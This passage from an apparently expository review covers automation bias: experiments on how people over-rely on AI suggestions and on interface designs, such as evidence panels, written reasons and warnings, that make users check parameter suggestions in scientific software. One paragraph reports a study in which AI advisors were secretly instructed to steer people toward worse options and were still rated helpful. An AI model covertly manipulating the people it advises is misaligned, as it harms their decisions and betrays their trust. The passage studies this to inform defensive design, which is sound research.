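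The agent's users also seem to have done better work. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that 55% of the analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it.

These percentages come from small groups. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), 11 of the 61 recruited analysts chose to work without the agent, so 55% is six people out of 11 and 6% is three out of 50. The 95% confidence interval for the 55% runs from about 23% to 83%. Because the analysts chose for themselves, the two groups may also have differed in skill, interest in the task, or how they liked to work. The gap is large enough to suggest that the agent prevented some mistakes, but random assignment would have been needed here too to confirm it.

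If the benefit is real, the cooperative gets fewer broken analyses, but it also gets analyses whose judgement calls came from the agent. A developer would call the agent a clear success based on the flaws alone, and a danger based on the 86% alone.

### Wrong answers instead of "I don't know"

A user who doubts a suggestion may have no better value to offer, and it is then sensible to leave the question open. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still do this when an AI offers an answer. Their paper, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, reports five experiments with a total of 3,132 participants, recruited online.

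Everyone was asked the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. In the first experiment, people without an AI declined 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult one. In a repeat with prerecorded wrong answers, the rates were 44% without an AI and 3% with one.

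The researchers picked details that people rarely write about online, so that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always invent an answer. The more capable models tested got most of the questions right, but all failed on the hardest. The experiments therefore show what people do when AI is wrong and nothing on the screen reveals it, but not how often AI misleads people.

In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, much as a filled-in default does. Half of the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. The shares of wrong answers below equal 100% minus the other two columns.

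| Condition | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| AI shown, no payment | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| No AI, payment | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| AI shown, payment | 7% | 14% | 79% |

With the AI's advice, the share of right answers fell from 27% to 7%, so some people must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. People who had an AI were also more confident. In the second experiment, average confidence without payment, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 30 for participants who had no AI and 76 for those who had one.

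Payment helped a little but left most of the effect in place. It doubled the share of right answers among people who saw the advice, from 7% to 14%, and raised the share who declined to answer from 1% to 7%. When people had to request the advice, those with money at stake asked for it about 4.5 times in six questions, instead of 5.3 in the third experiment. According to the table, the average person who saw the advice lost about 39 cents over the six questions, compared with 4 cents for someone without it, although anyone could have avoided a loss by typing "I don't know" each time.

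Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation cannot explain this, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants could not have known that. They had reason to expect an AI to know more than they did about an obscure film, and nobody told them their scores as they went along. If people who saw right advice would get 90% of the answers right, which the experiments did not test, following the AI would raise the overall share of right answers unless it was wrong more than about three quarters of the time.

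Good odds that a suggestion is right don't excuse confidence in it, because a person can follow a plausible guess and still report that it is a guess. In scientific software, the equivalent of "I don't know" might be a note that the data do not settle the value, an email to a statistician, or a paper that shows the map at two settings. If a filled-in value has the same effect as the film answers, users will do these things less often. Nobody has tested this with parameters, and the researchers point out that they have not tested advice that is usually right.

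A related experiment, published in *PNAS* in September 2026, tested deliberately bad advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes how Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues had 233 people rate their options in everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling criticism at work, before and after talking to an AI advisor. Each decision was designed to have one best option. Advisors secretly instructed to promote a worse one shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. Unlike the analysts, the people they advised ended up with something worse, but between 76% and 87% of them still called the advisors helpful.

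### Faulty advice to clinicians

Clinicians are a better comparison for scientists than members of the public, because they know their subject and often have their own answer. In the tumour-cell experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, the AI made pathology staff more accurate on average but led them to abandon right answers in about 7% of assessments. That rate is within the range of 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other medical specialties.

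Under time pressure, with ten seconds per image, the staff relied on the AI more, and it improved their estimates more. Wrong advice overturned right answers no more often than it did without time pressure, but when it did, the final answers were further from the truth. A busy user may therefore gain more from suggestions on average but make worse mistakes when a suggestion is bad. Other research on time pressure has had conflicting results, and some experiments found that people in a hurry rely on automation less.

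Researchers find larger effects when they plant the errors. A meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera, which Rosbach and colleagues cite, found that faulty decision support raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26% across tasks such as reading heart traces and giving drugs. Most of the programs in that analysis predate language models, which can also give fluent reasons for a wrong diagnosis.

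In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups and gave each doctor six written cases with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. For one group, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. That group scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the group with sound advice. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically.

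The 12-point gap combines the harm from faulty advice with the loss of good advice, which doctors in the comparison group had on every case. The researchers would have needed a third group with no advice to separate these effects. Still, the trial shows that a course on AI's weaknesses is not enough to make faulty advice harmless.

### When rejecting a suggestion takes work

Accepting a suggestion usually takes one click, while rejecting it means finding something better. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) directly varied how much effort rejecting a suggestion took, which hardly any of the experiments on defaults had done. They asked 2,784 online workers in the US to check figures for carbon dioxide emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Scientists do similar work when they collect data from published papers. The researchers controlled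 the suggestions, so they knew which were wrong.

Participants who had to correct errors as well as flag them changed fewer suggestions and accepted more wrong ones than those who only had to flag them. Correcting an error took little extra work, since the task included the table with the right figure. Replacing a Maxent multiplier takes an ecologist much more effort, so the effect could be larger in scientific software, although the experiment did not test such a task.

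A person's attitude to AI was the strongest predictor of performance. The researchers measured attitudes in a separate survey a week before the task, so performance could not have influenced the answers. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, while people who favoured automation accepted more bad suggestions. However, the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, and sceptics may differ in other ways, such as how carefully they read. Scepticism might also be less useful with a program that is nearly always right, because there would be fewer errors to catch and more good suggestions to reject by mistake.

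Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect. This seems to conflict with the film experiments, where payment improved accuracy. The results may differ partly because the film participants lost money for wrong answers and, in the later experiments, saw a reminder with every question. Scientists have stronger reasons than a bonus to get a result right, but the consequences of a mistake are less immediate. An ecologist who uses a wrong multiplier may face no consequences until another team tries to repeat the work, which may never happen.

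### Whether expertise protects

Many people assume that experts will notice when a suggestion is bad. The evidence is divided, partly because researchers have measured different things.

In the analyst trial, the agent's influence did not vary reliably with research experience, education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI. But almost everyone followed the agent, so a trial of 50 analysts could have detected only a strong protective effect. The analysts were also less senior than headlines about "top experts" implied. All had passed a test on the statistics of cause and effect, but nearly a third had worked in data analysis for two years or less.

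In other experiments, experts relied on AI less or checked it more. Pathology staff with more experience relied on the AI less, as did those who were more confident in their unaided estimates. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a study in which less experienced doctors were more likely to change a diagnosis when a program disagreed. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals worked on the same data-science hiring test with the same agent while thinking aloud. People who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, and finished less as a result.

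That study had 20 participants, who decided for themselves how much to delegate, so it can't prove that delegation caused the invalid work. It does describe a drawback of expertise that a simple comparison of output would miss. Ranking the participants by how many questions they completed might have favoured those who checked least.

Relying less on AI suggestions also doesn't always mean using them well. In experiments by Campagner and colleagues, radiologists reading knee scans resisted nearly all the wrong advice that contradicted them, but they also rejected most of the right advice. Resisting bad suggestions does not by itself show that experts use a program well, because an expert who ignored it entirely would resist them all.

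Skill can even make a tool less useful. In a study of 50 professional mammogram readers, described by the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, the six most skilled missed more of the difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection. Six readers are too few to say how common this is. The same article describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with altered prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but their estimates stayed as close to those prices as students' did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents mostly said they had relied on the property and the neighbourhood.

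Expertise seems to help most when it gives people an independent way to check the AI's suggestion. A pathologist can form an estimate from an image without the AI, and a data scientist can test whether code does what it should. There is no such check for the cooperative's choice between yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost. Analysts who know both methods well can see that each is defensible, so their knowledge may have protected them from bad methods but given them little reason to resist a good argument for either of these. The experiments did not directly compare choices with and without an independent check, so this explanation is a hypothesis that fits the results.

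### When people follow too little

Much research describes the opposite problem, *algorithm aversion*, which is the tendency to distrust advice from a machine and prefer a person's. Beck and colleagues report in their review of this work that people turn against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperforms humans overall. People who see a system's strengths before its weaknesses rely on it more and make more errors.

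Outside the film quiz, people usually give advice too little weight. They move about a third of the way towards it, when moving halfway would often be better. Rosbach and colleagues quote a figure of 54% for general practitioners who used an AI to assess cancer risk, so some professionals come close to the ideal.

The same person can show both over-reliance and aversion. An ecologist may keep a default multiplier for years without questioning it, then stop trusting the whole program after it suggests that sloths live on a glacier. The ecologist can easily spot that error, but not a multiplier that is slightly too low. Because aversion depends on noticing errors, it may protect users least from parameters whose errors they cannot see.

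The broadest evidence on teams of people and machines is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). People working with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. The losses came mainly in tasks where people chose between options, and there were signs of gains in tasks where they created something, such as text.

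The effect of combining people with AI also depended on which did better alone. Adding the AI tended to improve the result when people were better, but adding a person tended to make it worse when the AI was better, as one would expect if people can't tell which of the AI's answers to overrule. The benchmark is strict, however, because a team rarely knows in advance whether the person or the AI will do better. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and used weaker AI than today's. If better models now outperform people on more tasks, the losses could be more common, though newer systems may also give better explanations.

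For a developer, the 0.64 is a reason to offer suggestions, but the −0.23 is a reason not to expect a human check to catch the program's mistakes. A well-tested rule will usually choose the regularization better than a non-expert would, and a non-expert who overrides it at random will make the maps worse.

### From these experiments to a settings panel

None of these experiments gave a non-expert a parameter to set, and several of the differences affect how far the numbers apply.

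The pathology staff could compare the AI's estimate with their own, but non-experts often have no initial answer. Someone who has never heard of a regularization multiplier, for example, has no basis for judging its default value. The figures for doctors and pathologists may therefore understate how much novices would follow AI suggestions. The closest match to novices is the large group of analysts who had not taken a side when the agent made its suggestion.

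Another difference is that the analysts knew statistical methods but were new to farming cooperatives, whereas the ecologist knows sloths but is new to the method. Knowing the subject could protect the ecologist when a setting produces a result that a naturalist would recognise as wrong, such as a predicted range that extends into cold mountains. It would help little with a brain-imaging threshold, because a false cluster looks like a real one even to someone who knows the brain well.

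A default also differs in form from Claude Code's suggestions. Claude Code argued for its side in conversation, answered questions and supplied reasons that the analysts could reuse, while a default is only a number in a box. A default may persuade fewer people who are thinking about the choice, but it also affects people who never realise that there is a choice, and a trial of a conversational agent cannot measure that effect. The 86% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit for a default.

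Most of the participants also finished their task within a couple of hours, and their careers did not depend on the result. Scientists can rerun an analysis, ask a colleague and come back to it next week, which should make wrong suggestions easier to catch if something prompts them to look again. The surveys of published papers suggest that, for many settings, nothing prompts them to do so.

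## Showing a suggestion so that users check it

Users can fail to check a suggestion in two ways. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) call it weak automation bias when people follow a machine without looking at easily available contrary evidence, and strong automation bias when they know about the evidence and follow the machine anyway. They describe a 1992 flight-simulator experiment in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots complied, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, only a quarter made the same mistake. The figures don't show how many pilots had looked at the instruments. A designer would need to know this, because better evidence on the screen helps people who haven't looked but may not help those who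 have.

A designer can change when a suggestion appears, what form it takes, what reasons come with it and what the user must do to accept it. The experiments in this section used tasks such as diagnosis, puzzles and writing, and none asked people to set a parameter.

### Before or after the user's own attempt

Most programs fill in a value before the user has thought about it, which takes no time but gives the user no reason to form their own view. Romeo and Conti review several experiments that varied whether people saw an AI's answer before or after giving their own. In one, by Cabitza and colleagues, radiologists and cardiologists reading scans and heart traces were more accurate overall when they saw the AI's answer first, but they were also more likely to be swayed by wrong answers. In another, by Agudo and colleagues, people judging whether a defendant was guilty agreed with the AI's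 wrong assessments more often if they saw them before making up their minds.

Answering first also has a drawback. The clinicians tended to stick to their first answer when the AI contradicted it, and to trust the AI too much after it agreed with them. Showing the suggestion first will probably produce better results if the program is usually right and its mistakes are easy to see. If its mistakes are hard to see, it makes more sense to let the user think first.

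But a non-expert may have no first answer, or might defend a guess. A better question for the ecologist would be about sloths, such as which areas outside the recorded sites are likely to have them. The ecologist can then compare the program's map with an expectation that the program did not influence. This uses the same idea as the experiments, but nobody has tested whether a prediction about the subject protects people as well as a first answer to the question does.

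A third option is to show the suggestion only on request, but in the film quiz, most participants who could ask for advice did so. If users don't ask, a fixed default still determines the value, unless the box starts empty and the program can't run until they fill it in.

In an experiment with 40 people that Romeo and Conti describe, participants stayed closer to the AI's answer when they had less time to decide after seeing it. They trusted their own judgement more when they had longer to study the problem beforehand. Many scientific analyses take minutes to run, so the software can show its question about sloths while the ecologist is already waiting for the models to finish.

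### Evidence without a recommendation

A more radical option is to leave the recommendation out. Benk and Miller tested this with 290 people in the UK, who judged whether a particular theme was present in word puzzles. Each puzzle showed 16 words, some of them misleading. Participants did ten puzzles with feedback and ten without. The AI was right 70% of the time.

Participants worked with one of five designs. The table shows how each changed the evidence threshold for saying that the theme was there.

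| What participants saw | Evidence threshold, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| No AI | Baseline of 1.16 |
| A recommendation | 0.19 lower |
| A recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | 0.34 lower |
| A recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives | 0.21 lower |
| Evidence and uncertainty, but no recommendation | 0.09 lower (not significant) |

Overall accuracy was similar in all five groups, and so was people's ability to tell real themes from false ones. But each design with a recommendation lowered people's threshold, the amount of evidence they needed to say a theme was real. Tools for exploring alternatives did not remove this effect. The threshold also fell between the training puzzles and the test for people who saw a plain or explained recommendation, but stayed about the same for people who had no AI or saw only the evidence. Knowing more about the task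 made people better at spotting themes but did not affect their threshold. All the participants were members of the public, so the results are weak evidence about professionals.

People who had only the evidence took 48.5 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who had only a recommendation.

Showing evidence alone lowered the threshold by 0.09, but the margin of error runs from a drop of about 0.21 to a slight rise, so this design could have lowered it as much as a plain recommendation did. A lower threshold is not necessarily worse, because people were very cautious without an AI and the recommendations moved them towards the neutral point of zero. If a hypothetical person with a d′ of 1.5 went from a threshold of 1.16 to 0.82, as with the explained recommendation, they would spot 47% of the real themes instead of 34%, but would also accept 6% of the false ones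 instead of 3%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to accept a false theme than to miss a real one.

In Maxent, the equivalent would be a panel with no value filled in. It would show how models with different multipliers scored on held-back records, where each model went wrong, and how their maps differ. Judging by the puzzle results, this panel probably wouldn't lead to better settings than a recommendation would. But the ecologist might ask for about as much evidence as they would without the program, which matters if accepting a bad multiplier is worse than rejecting a good one.

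The panel would also take longer to use. An extra 20 seconds is trivial for one parameter but adds up to more than six minutes for twenty, and a non-expert may need much longer to read a diagnostic plot than to solve a word puzzle. The panel would not help if no diagnostic could reveal the error, as with the false clusters in brain imaging.

Developers who choose this design need to lay out the table carefully. If the program sorts the multipliers by score and highlights the top row, it is in effect recommending the multiplier in that row.

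Novices may also find it hard to use evidence without a recommendation. In *Can Less Be More?*, de Vries, Franke and Schrills asked 11 doctors and 10 medical students to diagnose and treat forearm fractures in children. One system recommended a diagnosis and treatment with reasons, while the other let users test several hypotheses and gave feedback on each. In cases with planted errors, the students seemed to do worse with the hypothesis-testing system, but the doctors did not. With only 21 people, the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance, but it is still a reason to test a diagnostics panel on novices before using it to replace a suggestion.

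### Several settings side by side

The program could also help non-experts by showing the results at several settings. An ecologist may not know whether a multiplier should be 1 or 3, but can compare two maps and see that one wrongly puts sloths on a cold plateau.

None of these experiments compared showing users the results of several settings with showing them a single suggested value. The nearest evidence comes from a hiring study by Kupfer and colleagues, which Romeo and Conti review. In it, 93 people used an AI dashboard to choose between job candidates. Some saw one overall matching score, and others saw separate scores for education, skills and personality. People with the single score spent less time checking, but their decisions were not measurably worse. Showing more detail may therefore make users look longer without improving their choices.

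Maps shown side by side need the same colour scale, or the ecologist may mistake a difference in shading for a difference in habitat. The choice of settings to show also affects which one looks moderate. A multiplier of 2 looks moderate between maps at 1 and 3, but high next to maps at 0.5 and 1. A sensible rule would be to cover the range of multipliers that score about equally well on held-back records, because the data can't separate them.

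The most serious danger is that users will choose the result they were hoping for. Suppose a brain-imaging program showed clusters at thresholds of p = 0.01 and p = 0.001. The laxer threshold, p = 0.01, would usually produce the fuller map, and a researcher looking for brain activity would be tempted to keep it. When a setting controls how easily an analysis finds an effect, the user should choose it before seeing the results. The sloth map is less vulnerable to this bias if the ecologist knows the animal and has no preference between the maps, but more vulnerable if a park authority is hoping for a large area.

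A range, such as "between 1 and 3", takes up less space and shows that the data don't determine the value. But each run of the analysis needs a single value. If the ecologist accepts "between 1 and 3" and the program uses 2, then 2 is the default, and the ecologist may not know it. The program can avoid this by running the analysis at both ends of the range and reporting what changes.

### Reasons and confidence

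Romeo and Conti's review offers little evidence that users spot a bad value by seeing the bad reasoning behind it, though developers often add reasons to a suggestion in that hope. In one experiment, 92 radiologists read mammograms with heatmaps that highlighted the areas on which the AI had based its assessment. The heatmaps improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they tended to encourage over-diagnosis, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the others. In other studies in the review, complex explanations added to people's mental workload, and very simple ones were especially misleading when the AI was wrong.

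A 2026 experiment by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, *Unveiling the hidden layer*, examined how this might happen. They asked 200 people online whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants could revise their answers after seeing an AI's answer. About half of them also saw how features of the car had influenced the AI's answer. The AI was normally right 98% of the time, but the researchers altered its input so that it was wrong in half the cases.

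People who found the AI more transparent followed it more, both when it corrected their mistakes and when it led them to switch from a right answer to a wrong one. In the statistical analysis, perceived transparency was itself associated with fewer of these harmful switches. But people who found the AI transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome. Both attitudes were associated with more harmful switches, and together they outweighed the benefit of transparency.

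This is weaker evidence against explanations than it seems, because the researchers randomly assigned the explanations but not how transparent people found the AI. People who already trusted it may have rated its reasoning as clearer. The explanations themselves correlated only weakly with harmful switches (0.105), which could easily be chance in a sample of 200. The experiment shows that people who feel they understand an AI can still follow it when it is wrong, but not that the explanations caused more errors.

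In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that explanations often fail because people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the ease of accepting it, and many explanations don't make checking easier. If an AI explains its answer to a question about a passage of text, for example, reading the explanation can take as much effort as reading the passage, so people have little reason to bother with the explanation.

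In five experiments, a total of 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people followed the AI's wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation. In harder mazes, they followed wrong answers less often when the AI gave an explanation, because checking it took much less effort than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced over-reliance more. Higher pay for right answers also reduced it, although bonuses had no consistent effect when people checked carbon emissions figures.

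The maze experiments and the disappointing results in the review are compatible, because their explanations differ in how much work they save. "3.0, because your records are spatially clustered" is a poor explanation for a non-expert, who would have to learn what clustering does to a model before disputing it. A map of the held-back sloth records that each model missed is much easier to check, since the ecologist may know at a glance that one of those records is a reliable sighting in good forest. The map would still probably help less than the maze explanations did, because nobody can verify a multiplier as conclusively as a route out of a maze.

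A confidence score has similar problems. In Benk and Miller's experiment, the threshold fell most in the group that saw an explanation and signs of uncertainty. Because the group saw both together, the drop can't be attributed to either one alone, but the signs of uncertainty clearly did not keep people cautious. For a parameter, "92% confident" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the value is the best of those tested, that it is good enough, or that the final map is right. A statement such as "3.0 scored best in three of the four test regions" is more useful, because the ecologist can look at the fourth.

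### What the user must do to accept

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that makes people think before they can continue. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied forcing to AI advice in a 2021 experiment where 199 people chose substitutes for ingredients in meals. In their three forcing designs, people had to request the AI's advice, wait for it, or answer first and then revise. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than with plain explanations. Accounts differ on what happened when the AI was right. Romeo and Conti report that the forcing designs and the plain explanations did about equally well, while Vasconcelos and colleagues write that forcing also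 reduced reliance on correct advice. Participants liked the forcing designs less and found them more demanding. People who enjoy mental effort benefited most, so forcing may be least helpful to the users who most need it.

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) reports the best recent test, in which some students in a data science course at a US university had to write down their reasons for accepting or rejecting AI suggestions. Each student wrote a short proposal for a data analysis and received eight suggestions for improving it from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model. Four were sound. The other four each had a deliberate flaw: an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant data source, an illogical interpretation of possible results, and a structure that did not suit a proposal. One group of 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion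 with a click. Another group, with 64 students in the final analysis, also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

| | Accept or reject only | With a written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions rejected | 19% | 14% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

Writing reasons reduced students' acceptance of flawed suggestions by 24 percentage points. Students also accepted slightly more of the sound suggestions, but that difference could be due to chance.

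A third group, of 62 students, had a button for accepting every suggestion at once, as many commercial writing tools do, and 32% of them used it. A technical fault prevented students in this group from selecting more than one suggestion individually, so Tao and colleagues used the group only as a rough baseline. Even so, the 32% is almost the same as the 31% of students who accepted all eight suggestions by clicking on each one. A separate "Accept" button for every parameter may therefore make a decision look considered without changing how people decide.

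Among students who didn't accept every suggestion, those who wrote reasons took a median of 297 seconds, compared with 121 seconds for those who only clicked, a difference of about 22 seconds per suggestion.

Many students also gave thin reasons. They accepted flawed suggestions with phrases such as "worth adding", and some pasted in the same words several times. Only 14 of those who rejected the invented theory mentioned that something was factually wrong with it. More often, they rejected it because it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it. A student who rejects a false theory because it doesn't suit their argument might reject a true one for the same reason. Tao and colleagues also point out that writing reasons lets people use what they know but doesn't fill gaps in their knowledge, so it may mostly help those who are already well prepared. This is a serious limitation for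 non-experts in a method.

The experiment can't show why writing reasons helped. Students who wrote them spent longer on each decision, and being asked for reasons may have made them suspect that something was wrong. Half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than a good program would produce, and this share strongly affects the result. If only one suggestion in ten were flawed and people accepted and rejected at the same rates as in the experiment, those who write reasons would make the right decision 83% of the time, compared with 76% for people who only click and 90% for someone who accepts everything. Writing reasons would still be better than accepting everything if letting a flaw through is more than about twice as bad as losing a sound suggestion. That is plausible for a setting that can invalidate a paper, but not for the size of plot labels.

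The wording of the prompt also matters. Ghosh and colleagues asked 214 people to review an AI's plan for a writing task and the resulting draft. Some had to consider the hidden assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if an important step changed, some did both, and some did neither. Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding to people's mental workload. Combining the two prompts appeared to bring no benefit and may even have made matters worse. Yet people thought the "what if" questions were more helpful. As with the ingredients, people did not prefer the design that protected them best, so a developer can't choose between prompts by asking users which they like.

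Scientific software can answer many "what if" questions by running the analysis again, but it can't easily tell whether people have searched for sloths only near roads. Asking the ecologist about assumptions is therefore a way to get information that the program doesn't have.

Designers sometimes take the easier approach of reminding users that the decision is theirs. Matschak and colleagues recommend such a message because people in their experiment followed more wrong advice when they held the AI responsible. But in the hiring study, emphasising responsibility did not make people check more.

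### Reminders that the AI can be wrong

Many AI products already have a warning, which takes a few seconds to read. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in three experiments. Participants pretended to be clinicians and diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI labelled each picture. Its labels were correct about 83% of the time but always wrong for one mixture of cells. The error rates below are for that mixture.

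In the first experiment, 175 students read either that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, that it was right 80% of the time, or nothing about its accuracy. Their error rates were 13%, 20% and 29%, respectively. The clearest difference was between students who read "20% wrong" and those who read nothing, and it appeared only in the second half of the work with the AI. Error rates did not differ reliably between the two groups that read about the AI's accuracy.

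In the second experiment, people who read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes had an error rate of about 17%, compared with 30% for those who didn't. But in the third experiment, the same warning made almost no difference while the AI was on, with error rates of 32% for people who had read it and 35% for those who hadn't. People who worked without the AI made errors only 4% of the time. After the AI was switched off, the rates were 15% with the warning and 24% without it. Warned participants might have picked up less of the AI's bias, but the difference was not significant.

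The same warning had different effects in two very similar experiments, so a developer shouldn't depend on it. The students in Tao's experiment also had a note on the screen that AI content can include mistakes, but those who only clicked still accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions.

Part of the problem may be that a general warning doesn't help people tell which suggestions are wrong. In the first tissue experiment, students who had no information about the AI's accuracy estimated that it was wrong 22% of the time, which was close to the truth. They had noticed that it made mistakes but still followed many of its wrong suggestions.

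A more specific warning might work better. Jovchevski and colleagues propose that systems present "defeaters", a philosophical term for reasons to doubt a particular belief. In Maxent, this could be a message, shown only when the user's records lie along roads, that the rule for choosing the multiplier often fails for such records. The proposal is untested, but the message would give the ecologist something to check.

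### One dialogue before and after

The following dialogue is invented. It appears after the ecologist has loaded the sloth records.

> **Regularization multiplier: 3.0 (recommended)**
> Our AI selected this value by analysing your data. Confidence: 92%.
> AI can make mistakes.
> [Accept and run]

The ecologist can't check any of this without learning about regularization, and accepting takes one click. A redesigned version has three screens.

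> **1. While the models are running**
> Where do you expect to find sloths outside the recorded sites? Mark the areas on the map, or skip this step.
>
> **2. Compare the maps**
> These maps use multipliers of 1, 2 and 3. Striped land changes from one map to another. Red dots are held-back records that the model missed.
> Which map fits best? [1] [2] [3] [Not sure]
>
> **3. Make your choice**
> The program suggests 3, which scored best in three of four test regions. In our tests, this rule chose a poor value for one data set in five, mostly when records followed roads. About half of your records are close to a road.
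> What does your choice assume about where people have looked for sloths?
> [Use 1] [Use 2] [Use 3] [Run all three and report what changes]

The figure of one in five is also invented.

| Change | Finding behind it | Task in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The user marks the expected range first | People who saw an AI's answer first followed more of its errors (Romeo and Conti) | Judging guilt, reading scans and heart traces |
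| Maps and missed records replace "by analysing your data" | Explanations helped when they made checking easier (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | Mazes |
| No value is filled in, and the evidence comes before the suggestion | Recommendations lowered the evidence threshold (Benk and Miller) | Word puzzles |
| A failure rate replaces the confidence score | "20% wrong" led to fewer errors than no information (Vicente and Matute) | Invented tissue samples |
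| The user writes down an assumption | Written reasons reduced the acceptance of flawed suggestions (Tao and colleagues), and a question about assumptions worked best (Ghosh and colleagues) | Student proposals, AI plans for writing |
| The user can leave the value open | People rarely said "I don't know" once an AI had answered | Film quiz |

Every finding in the table comes from another kind of task, and some of the changes go beyond what the researchers tested. Benk and Miller, for example, did not test showing the evidence before the recommendation. People may also ignore a button for leaving the value open.

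The new dialogue also needs at least two extra runs of the model and more of the ecologist's time. If the times from the other tasks carry over, reading the evidence and writing the reason would add about 40 seconds, not counting the time to mark the map. That is reasonable for a setting that can change the range by hundreds of thousands of square kilometres. If the software showed the same three screens for every parameter, the ecologist would soon fill in the boxes without checking the suggestions.

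The changes might also work less well together than separately, as the two prompts did in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, so a developer should test them one at a time. The written question has the strongest evidence, but it probably needs the maps too, because an ecologist who has seen only the number 3.0 has very little to write about.

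## What users learn and what they lose

A dialogue that makes the ecologist think hard about one multiplier may not help them choose the next. After mapping ten species, they might be able to choose a multiplier without help, or they might only know where to click. People debating AI and skill often confuse three outcomes that researchers have to measure separately.

*Working with help* is how good the map is when the program makes suggestions. *Understanding* is whether the ecologist can explain what the multiplier does and recognise data for which the suggested value is wrong. *Working later without help* is whether they can build a sound model for a new species with the suggestions switched off. An ecologist can do well on one of these and badly on another. Someone who copies a good routine may make sound maps for years without being able to explain them, and a person can explain regularization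 well but still pick a bad value.

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that usage records show only what people produce with a tool, such as the number of maps an ecologist makes. Learning has to last and carry over to new problems, so measuring it requires taking the tool away. Smooth practice can even be a bad sign, because recalling facts and correcting mistakes slow people down but often make learning last longer. A program that removes this effort may also remove some of the learning.

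| Task in the experiment or study | Main outcomes measured |
|---|---|
| Diagnosing lung cancer from scans | Working with help, working later without help |
| School mathematics | Working with help, working later without help |
| Learning a programming library | Working with help, understanding |
| Building a prediction model with an agent | Working with help, understanding |
| Finding growths during colonoscopy (two studies) | Working later without help; one study also measured working with help |

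None of these tasks involved choosing a parameter in scientific software, although building the prediction model comes close.

### Trainees who learned from an AI

The best evidence that suggestions can teach comes from *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), which reports two experiments at a teaching hospital in China with medical trainees who were new to reading scans. In the first, 336 trainees heard a one-hour lecture on lung disease and attended a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases. They then classified 30 new CT scans, half of them showing cancer, as benign or malignant.

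The AI outlined the suspicious nodule in green, estimated the probability of cancer and listed seven of the nodule's features, such as volume and location. The researchers randomly assigned trainees to have this help only in the workshop, only on the 30 scans, in both or in neither. The table shows the share of scans that each group of 84 trainees classified correctly.

| | No AI on the 30 scans | AI on the 30 scans |
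|---|---|---|
| No AI in the workshop | 67.8% | 75.5% |
| AI in the workshop | 71.0% | 81.3% |

Having the AI only on the 30 scans raised trainees' accuracy by 7.7 percentage points, which is its benefit as a tool. Its benefit as a trainer was smaller. Trainees who had it only in the workshop, and then worked without it, gained 3.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 6.3), or about one more correct scan in 30.

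If a probability above 50% counts as a diagnosis of cancer, the AI classified 25 of the 30 scans correctly, or 83.3%. So even the best group would have done slightly better by always following it.

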